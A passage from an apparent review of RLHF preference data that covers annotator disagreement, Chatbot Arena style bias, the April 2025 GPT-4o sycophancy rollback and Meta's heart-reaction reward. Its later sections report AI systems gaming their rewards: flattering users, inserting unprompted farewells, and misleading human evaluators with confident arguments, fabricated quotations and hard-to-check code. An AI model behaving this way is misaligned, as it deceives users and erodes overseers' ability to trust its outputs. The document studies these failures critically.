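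Voting also strengthens a shared bias. If each annotator has a 55% chance of preferring a list when two responses are otherwise equal, single labels give the list a reward gap of 0.20. With a vote of three, the list wins 57.5% of the time and the gap rises to 0.30. At an optimisation pressure of 10, a policy that began with lists in half its responses would use them in 95% with the vote and 88% without it.

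Voting also uses up labels. In a simple model of random error, the information in a label grows with the square of its margin over chance. By that measure, three comparisons with one label each (72% agreement) contain about twice as much information as one comparison decided by a vote of three labellers (77%). This supports OpenAI's choice to label more comparisons rather than take votes. Voting is more useful for a small test set, where every wrong label distorts the result.

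Calling in extra annotators only when the first ones disagree, as NVIDIA did, saves money because most items need no more labels. How the labels are then combined matters more. Keeping only the closest three of the five discards the dissenters, whereas a vote among all five would at least count them. Extra labels may also fail to produce a clear answer. When Dsouza and Kovatchev added labels from the other task format to their most disputed pairs, agreement on those pairs rose only from far below chance to about chance level. They concluded that adding the labels had much the same effect as discarding the pairs. The extra labels came from the same two people, so new annotators might have helped more.

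### Discussion and rulings

Discussion can recover information that voting ignores. An annotator who notices an invented quotation that two others missed would be outvoted, but could persuade them by pointing it out. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. That figure can't be compared with agreement between people working separately, because the researchers talked in order to agree, and the more confident person may have prevailed. A better test of discussion is whether the same people agree more often on new items that they label alone.

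Recording each person's label and reason before the discussion preserves their original views. The written justifications in HelpSteer3 offer some of the same benefit without a meeting. If one annotator writes that the code fails on an empty list and another writes that the explanation is friendlier, a reviewer can see that they judged the responses on different grounds.

An expert or senior colleague can also settle disputes. This is quick and consistent, and it suits questions that need specialist knowledge or an interpretation of the guidelines. But it gives one person's habits a lot of influence. If a quarter of pairs are disputed, and the expert settles 60% of those in favour of the longer response while the other labels split evenly, 52.5% of all labels will favour length. The resulting gap of 0.10 multiplies the odds of a longer response by 2.7 at a pressure of 10. Having two experts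 rule separately on a sample would help show whether their decisions reflect a shared standard or personal taste.

### Letting reward models find the doubtful labels

Paying people to recheck labels is expensive, so some researchers have tried to find the errors automatically. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models scored the rejected response higher on average, even though they had been trained on the label for that pair.

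The team checked the method against GPT-4's choices on separate pairs. Those choices matched 95.6% of the labels that the models supported most strongly, 54.4% of those where the average was near zero, and 16.4% of those the models most strongly contradicted. In one pair with an average near zero, a user asked for help with a running routine, and both responses asked for more detail in almost the same way.

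The researchers trained one reward model on only the lowest-ranked tenth of the data and another on only the next tenth. Both did worse than random guessing on the validation set. Reversing the labels in these two groups improved both models, and the researchers conclude that many of the original labels were wrong.

This may be true of careless errors, but the method is dangerous when the data contains a shortcut. Ten models trained on the same labels will tend to learn the same shortcut. Their predictions will then count against labels that contradict it, such as those where an annotator rightly preferred a concise answer. When Singhal and colleagues' reward model was confidently wrong, it nearly always favoured the longer response, so reversing the labels in those cases would remove the best evidence against the length bias. GPT-4 is a weak check on this because it prefers formatted text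 more strongly than people do.

For ambiguous pairs, the researchers recommend label smoothing, which is safer. Training then treats the preferred response as, say, 90% likely to be better, not certain to be. The reward gap for a single pair levels off at ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, instead of growing as long as training continues. Smoothing also helped on the tenth of the data with the strongest support from the models. A reward model trained only on those pairs with ordinary labels quickly fitted them by learning what the team calls surface patterns, so labels that seem beyond dispute can also teach a shortcut.

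Before reversing any flagged labels, people should read a sample of the flagged pairs and compare the responses' length and formatting with the rest of the data. If most of the flagged labels favour the shorter response, the models are probably wrong.

### When the dispute is the finding

Every method so far treats disagreement as something to remove. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of it reflects differences in what people want. They obtained the individual labels for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which had previously been published only in combined form. The HelpSteer2 labels included those for samples that NVIDIA had dropped. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotations each.

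They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had marked a tie or only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is far below the 0.791 for helpfulness scores, partly because it includes the dropped samples and partly because it measures agreement on the difference between two scores, which combines the errors in both.

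NVIDIA's last filter removed only about a tenth of the samples, so more than half of the diverging pairs must still be in the published HelpSteer2, where a single combined score hides the disagreement.

To find out why annotators had disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to a pair. The table shows the most common causes.

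| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

For some pairs of responses, it is hard to say that an annotator who chose either one was mistaken. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. In a HelpSteer2 pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes the server's strengths in the first person, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input.

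The two leading causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2 are also the two best-studied shortcuts. If 57% of labels favour the longer answer, every annotator may lean slightly towards length, or some may strongly prefer detail and others brevity. Bradley-Terry training can't distinguish these cases.

Zhang and colleagues then examined how reward models score disputed pairs. Ideally, a model would give the two responses similar scores. But on HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined scores separated the responses by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify disputed pairs. Given a random disputed pair and a random agreed pair, this method picked out the disputed one 40% to 49% of the time with the ordinary reward models they tested, slightly worse than guessing. This was true even of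 models trained on every individual label.

AI judges behave similarly. On MultiPref, a standard judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on.

The researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. It learns an average and a variance from all the individual labels, and identifies a pair as disputed when the averages are close and the variances are large. On MultiPref, the model picked out the disputed pair 61.5% of the time and predicted preferences as accurately as an ordinary model. A related version reached 65% on HelpSteer2. This is an improvement, but it still misses many disputes.

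One weakness in the case that most disagreement reflects real preferences is that the researchers inferred the causes themselves by reading the pairs, and their agreement on those causes was moderate, with kappas of 0.58 and 0.59. They also can't tell a person who wants more detail from one who was in a hurry and picked the longer answer, because both would produce a dispute about length. And if settled personal tastes caused most disagreement, the disputed pairs should stay mostly the same when the task format changes, but in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study they mostly changed.

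Three HelpSteer2 researchers also co-wrote *Diverging Preferences*, yet HelpSteer3 still drops the most disputed pairs. The two positions are partly compatible. A company that trains a single reward model needs labels that agree reasonably well on which response is better, and the HelpSteer2 paper acknowledges that differences can come from subjectivity instead of misunderstanding. But if a company publishes only the combined labels, others cannot study what it removed.

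### Unstable ratings in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues challenge both sides by arguing that some labels may not express a preference. They tested this by checking whether annotators rated consistently. One person in PRISM saw the same exchange three times (a user's "Hello" and a short greeting in reply) and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, so recording that person's disagreement with others would preserve nothing of value.

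Their main analysis uses PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared each person's ratings of similar prompts and counted scores at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. Ratings were inconsistent in 36% of 673 cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing them. But if the two halves are equal in size, removing one shifts the overall average by only half the difference between them.)

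The researchers conclude that inconsistency doesn't average out, because it makes the result more lenient. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a team couldn't use them to screen for it when hiring.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so the filter could favour people who make no distinctions. Inattention could also explain the inconsistent annotators' leniency. If most prompts deserve about 90, a person who clicks at random will average 50 and look both inconsistent and lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear cases. This makes pure carelessness a less likely explanation, but doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right.

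The evidence is also narrow. The 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the prompts differed enough that the researchers expected one to be rated higher. On the three pairs of equivalent prompts, scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Annotators rated prompts rather than choosing between responses, and the researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

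Their method is still worth adopting on a small scale, because showing annotators a few items again after some weeks separates many guesses from settled views. If two annotators disagree and both repeat their choices, they probably do hold different views. If either changes their choice, collecting another label is more useful than discussing the item. Repeating items won't reveal annotators who consistently use a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer, because they will make the same choice again.

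### Which disputes to settle and which to record

Adjudication should settle disputes about facts, such as whether a quotation is genuine or a program runs, as well as disputes about whether a response followed an explicit instruction and what the guidelines mean. Someone with the relevant knowledge and access to sources should decide factual disputes, since a vote among people who cannot check the answer is a poor substitute. Rulings on what the guidelines mean should be added to the guidelines so that the same dispute doesn't recur.

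A senior colleague can settle a dispute about style if the annotators stand in for the designers, but the team should record the disagreement if the project is meant to learn what users like. The team should also record disagreements about aesthetic taste and contested moral questions. It should note when people read a prompt in different ways too, because the best response may be one that neither annotator saw, such as a question about what the user meant.

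Recording a dispute means keeping each annotator's label and reason, and training on how the votes split rather than on the majority choice. If three of four annotators prefer a response, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its reward ln 3, or about 1.10, above the other's, whereas a majority label treats the pair as if all four had agreed. If the annotators split two to two, the rewards are equal.

This alone won't preserve the minority's preference in the trained model. At an optimisation pressure of 10, a reward gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of the majority's response by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A developer who wants both kinds of answer has to use the record in another way, such as letting users choose a style or training the model to ask when a request is unclear.

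Asking the user for clarification can lower a model's score in evaluations. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to ambiguous prompts, those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, while those that covered several readings averaged 8.48.

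## Prompts and votes from real users: InstructGPT, Chatbot Arena and GPT-4o

Annotators who disagree about how much detail a user wanted are usually guessing, because someone else wrote the prompt. Developers can involve real users by collecting their prompts and paying annotators to judge the responses, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. They can also let users judge the responses too, as Chatbot Arena does with votes and ChatGPT does with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. There is a good case that real prompts protect against shortcuts, but users' judgments have introduced new shortcuts.

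### Prompts from customers

A feature that predicts quality on invented prompts may not predict it on real ones. Suppose a team invents prompts that mostly ask for explanations, and the longer response is better on 80% of them. Its users mostly want quick facts, and the longer response is better on only 40% of their prompts. Even if every label is correct, a reward model that uses only length will learn from the invented prompts to score the longer response higher by ln(80/20), or 1.39. It will be 80% accurate on held-out invented prompts but only 40% accurate on users' prompts. If it had been trained on labels for users' prompts, it would have scored the longer response 0.41 lower than the shorter one.

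The InstructGPT team had to start with prompts that contractors invented, because people rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. The contractors based some of these prompts on the uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. The team trained a first model on the prompts and released it in early 2021 on the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models, then collected the prompts that customers sent. According to Ouyang and colleagues, customers supplied about 26,600 of the 33,200 prompts used to train the reward model, and all 31,000 used to train the policy with that reward model.

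A customer building an application may send the same template thousands of times with a different name or article in it. The team therefore removed prompts that began with the same long stretch of text, and took no more than about 200 from any one customer. It also put all of a customer's prompts in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so that a model could not do well on the test by training on similar prompts from the same customer.

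The cap limits the influence of heavy users but does not remove it. Customers contributed an average of 5.35 prompts each to the reward model's training data, so a customer who reached the cap contributed as many prompts as 37 average customers.

Nearly half of the customers' prompts (46%) asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and 8% were chat. Classification tasks and questions with fixed answers, which are common in academic datasets because a program can score them, together made up only about 18% of the customers' prompts.

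To see how much this difference mattered, the team trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of academic tasks, FLAN and T0. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time.

Some of that advantage came from InstructGPT's preference training, which the other two models did not have. InstructGPT's base policy is a fairer comparison, because it too had only imitated written answers. The FLAN model won 30% of comparisons against it, and the T0 model won 27%. But customers had supplied only 1,430 of the 12,725 prompts that the base policy learned from, and contractors had written the rest. So the result is strong evidence against training on tasks chosen for being easy to score, but weaker evidence that prompts have to come from users. The team could have tested that directly by training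 one reward model on the contractors' prompts and another on the customers', but did not.

### Crowdworkers, consent and missing users

For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers started conversations with their own requests and chose between the model's replies. This method requires no customer data, and the person judging a reply knows what the question meant. But someone paid to hold a conversation does not need the answer. A crowdworker who asks for a recipe will probably never cook it, so they won't find out that the oven temperature is wrong.

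InstructGPT's annotators, by contrast, usually worked with prompts that customers had written to meet a real need, but they could not see the context in which the customer would use the response. They marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous.

Using customers' prompts also requires their consent. Each time customers switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI notified them that it might train on their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used only Playground prompts because informed consent was easier to get there than in finished products. They also filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts.

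These safeguards make the sample less representative. Leaving out finished products excludes most of the people who use them, and a filter for personal information will probably remove many requests to improve a CV or answer a private letter. The customers were not typical either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, and about 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that a customer's interests can differ from those of its product's users. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

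### Style in the Chatbot Arena votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter their own prompts and vote between responses from two unnamed models. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes and ranks the models by their scores. A 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes between the two.

Voters have no guidelines, and their votes favour longer responses by about the same margin as paid annotators' labels do. In August 2024 the site's operators, a research group called LMSYS, tried to separate this preference from the quality of the models. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the formula:

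P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z compares the two responses on one feature, either length or the number of headers, lists or bold passages. For length, the calculation starts with the difference between the token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore counts as small between responses of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) but large between responses of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). Putting the values on a common scale then makes the weights γ comparable.

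The weight for length was 0.249, and the weights for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response that is longer by one standard deviation wins 56% of votes against an equally strong opponent. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer responses that contain them.

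The table shows how the correction changed some models' ranks. Models with similar scores can share a rank. "Hard prompts" is a category of more demanding requests.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
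| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Two small models had ranked level with much larger ones partly because of how their responses looked. But like other corrections for length, this one can penalise responses that are longer for a good reason. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a problem step by step, which makes its response longer and more likely to be right. The correction also changes only the ranking, so a reward model trained on the votes still learns the preference for length.

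The corrections for length and formatting did not account for tone. The site's operators, who now publish under the name Arena, later had an AI model classify the tone of each response. Very positive responses won 64% of votes against neutral ones, and neutral responses lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the model to insult them. This analysis is also observational, so positive responses may have won partly because they were better in other ways.

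### The experimental Llama 4

A dispute in April 2025 showed that a developer can gain a higher Arena score by optimising a model for these votes. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, its announcement cited an Arena score of 1417, which belonged to an "experimental chat version" and not to the model that people could download. LMArena, as the site's operators then called themselves, said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to optimise for human preference (both statements are quoted in Willison, 2025).

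LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', and often used emoticons. The model was also among those that lost the most when Arena corrected for tone and emojis. The downloadable version ranked only 32nd, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

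Meta said in its defence that it experiments with many versions and had tuned this one for conversation. Despite its title, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Meta has not published how it tuned the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it trained on Arena votes or on other signals that favour the same style.

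Selection alone can also raise a score. Developers could test models privately on the Arena and publish only the best result, which amounts to best-of-N selection with voters in place of a reward model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models there in the month before Llama 4 came out. To measure the effect of selection, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably luck, but four other models ranked between the two. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

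Real variants differ, so choosing among them yields a larger gain, part of which reflects real differences in how much voters like them. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The paper's simulations are less reliable on the size of the gain, because one passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants and another gives about 50 points for 20.

Singh and colleagues also trained models to imitate responses, varying the share of Arena data in the training set. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The researchers see a risk of overfitting to the Arena. The gain might also show that training on real prompts helps models answer real prompts, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work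 for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

### The argument for crowd votes

LMArena's best argument for its votes is that they predict how well a reward model will work in training. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues collected 16,038 votes from 6,120 people, reasoning that with so many voters, no one person's taste would dominate. They then used each of nine reward models to train a copy of the same small Llama model with DPO, and entered the trained models on the Arena. Only five of the nine scored higher than the original model. A reward model's accuracy in predicting the collected votes was the best guide to how well the trained model did, better than its accuracy in picking correct answers to questions in mathematics, science and programming.

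But the trained models were also judged by Arena votes, so a taste that most voters share would raise both figures. Frick and colleagues' results suggest this happened to some extent. On hard prompts, a rule that always chose the longer response matched 59.8% of votes, a higher share than five of the reward models they tested. The best AI judges matched only 68.6%. On questions with verifiable answers, the same rule was right 46% of the time on average, and only 31% of the time in programming. When the researchers corrected the final scores for style, the votes predicted them slightly less well, while the verifiable questions predicted them as well as before.

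The votes are good evidence of what Arena visitors prefer on a quick reading, but weaker evidence of correctness, because visitors often do not know the answers to their own questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few weeks after the Llama 4 dispute, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered users. It also validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

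On 29 April, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses.

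Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the idealised formula shows how such changes could together increase flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response 0.20 lower than a candid one, and each of two changes adds 0.12 to the flattering response's score. If the base policy flatters half the time and the optimisation pressure is 10, training with neither change reduces flattery to 12%, training with one reduces it to 31%, and training with both raises it to 60%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals.

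Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, showed no cause for alarm, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' reaction outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

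The A/B test could not have been an independent check, because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training on those ratings had taught the model to flatter users, the flattery would have raised the same ratings and looked like an improvement. The testers were the only check that did not depend on what users liked at the time.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

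OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy or deception as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results are good. It is adding sycophancy tests to its release process and plans to let volunteers try some models early. Most of these measures would catch a flattering model after training. The main measure that addresses the reward is a promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, but OpenAI did not explain how it would measure satisfaction over the long term.

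OpenAI established that the released model was sycophantic and that the update included the new reward based on thumbs-up ratings. It did not show that the ratings caused the sycophancy, though people often cite this episode as proof that they did. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the new reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed, or whether the update would have failed without them. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

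### Training on heart emojis

Meta has published the comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack, though for a different signal. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart, using a million responses, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, a large Meta model, changing only how much weight this reward had relative to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

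| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love Reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with weight 0 | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The most heavily trained version said goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation, sometimes in every message. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which keep a conversation going.

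Users who liked a conversation put a heart on its last message, so the reward model learned to favour replies that looked like last messages, even though no user had made a mistake. Careful annotators comparing two replies to the same prompt would probably have rejected an unprompted farewell, but users give a heart to a single reply without seeing an alternative. A missing heart is also little evidence about a reply's quality, because about 99.9% of responses never receive one.

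The team avoided the most familiar shortcut, making responses longer, by checking beforehand that the reward model's scores hardly depended on length. Response length then changed by no more than 2%. They had less success with safety, because users seldom reward a refusal, even a justified one. Removing such examples from the training data hardly helped. The reward model was also poor at telling true responses from false ones.

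Han and colleagues say they achieved the 28% increase while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score and a decline in safety. The increase is also small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 responses to 128. They estimate that the increase is between 19% and 37%, but they calculated this range as if every prompt were independent. If a few people gave many hearts each, the true range would be wider.

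The increase in hearts also doesn't show that users were better off. Before choosing the signal, the team had found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. But that correlation came from a model that had not been trained to attract hearts. For the trained versions, the team reported the change in hearts but not whether users came back more often.

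### What each practice can correct

Sampling prompts from real use is the better protection against shortcuts, because it changes which features accompany quality in the training pairs. It works only if annotators can tell which response is better, and if no single customer or type of task dominates the sample. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the result of training better than its average accuracy did, and they suggest that a policy exploits whichever area the reward model is least accurate in. A large sample of ordinary requests can include almost no prompts from such an area, as InstructGPT's did with false premises, so developers also need people to write rare cases deliberately.

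A sample of user prompts also goes out of date. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Prompts collected before that change would have included few of the conversations in which flattery does the most harm.

Users' judgments reduce shortcuts only for things they can judge immediately, such as whether an explanation was clear to them or a joke was funny. Even for these, the reward needs a limit. Han and colleagues suggest counting the predicted hearts only when a response already scores well for helpfulness. This should allow a farewell at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. Developers also need at least one measure of success that they have not trained on.

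Developers can use ratings without making them a reward. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. With users' consent, developers could send conversations that received a thumbs-down to annotators who have time to check the facts, then train on the annotators' labels. The annotators should also see some responses that received a thumbs-up, because users seldom complain about responses that flatter them.

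## Errors that careful annotators miss

Sending doubtful conversations to annotators who have time to check the facts helps only if they can find the errors, and even careful annotators miss some. The answer to a question about a story may depend on one sentence in the middle of a long text, and a program may fail only on inputs that nobody thinks to try. If annotators regularly accept errors like these, training can reward wrong answers as much as correct ones.

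### Training a model against human checks

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks to test whether this happens. In the first, a model read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The problems had an average of 34 unit tests, each of which ran the program on a given input and compared its output with the right one. A program was correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

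The team trained small models (7 billion parameters) with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for code, so they watched how people check code and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team then gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude rule correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

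Human evaluators then judged responses from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programs |
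|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong responses that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

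Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often exposed the error, for instance by arguing for option A and then choosing B. Trained models argued consistently for one answer and supported it with better-chosen quotations, some of them invented. One question was about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would gain money, and quoted figures in the billions that Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. An evaluator agreed because of these figures, although they were about national economies and had no direct bearing on publishers' income.

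The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators found them hard to follow and relied on tests instead. One of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

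### A dispute about the training

The experiment became a standard example of RLHF teaching a model to deceive, but its training setup had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story, so their rewards could not teach the policy which answers were right.

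Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena reward, the full stories, a newer Llama model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the newer model or the prompt also made a difference. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the task-specific training, and they only inspected the programming setup, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

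Wen's team replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The second point would be more convincing if their paper had mentioned it. Withholding the story also goes further than limiting a reader's time, because a hurried reader can still look up a quotation.

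The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It weakens the finding about human evaluators much less, because they had the whole passage and still accepted about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers.

### An assertive tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to vary the style of responses, without training a model to persuade. They told five language models to write either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty and, in a separate comparison, either in technical language or as if to a child. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response. The researchers, whom the paper calls "experts" (its quotation marks), checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table leaves out responses that refused the request.

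| Style requested | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |

The crowdworkers reported about a tenth as many factual errors as the researchers did in assertive responses, and more than half as many in cautious ones. If the researchers are right, the assertive responses contained more errors than the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported fewer in them. Complexity made little difference to how many errors the crowdworkers reported. Cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

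The researchers' figures are based on at most about 60 responses per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The gap between their figure and the crowdworkers' for assertive responses is too large to be chance, but some of it may be because the crowdworkers rushed. They were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and look for seven kinds of error in each response, but the pay and the typical hourly earnings imply that they spent under three minutes on each pair of responses.

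Assertive responses also received higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), so a reward model trained on such scores could learn to reward the tone that hides errors. Length penalties can make this worse. Lamparth and colleagues tested one that made the policy more confident and less accurate.

### Why this differs from carelessness

Careless errors affect good and bad responses alike, so collecting more labels averages them out. Wen's evaluators were not careless. They used the full three minutes on questions. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. In each of the three experiments, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

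Hosking's crowdworkers also looked reliable by the usual measures. As an attention check, a first round with a similar setup included responses taken from a different prompt, and the crowdworkers scored these lower over 97% of the time. Their agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a level the paper counts as good.

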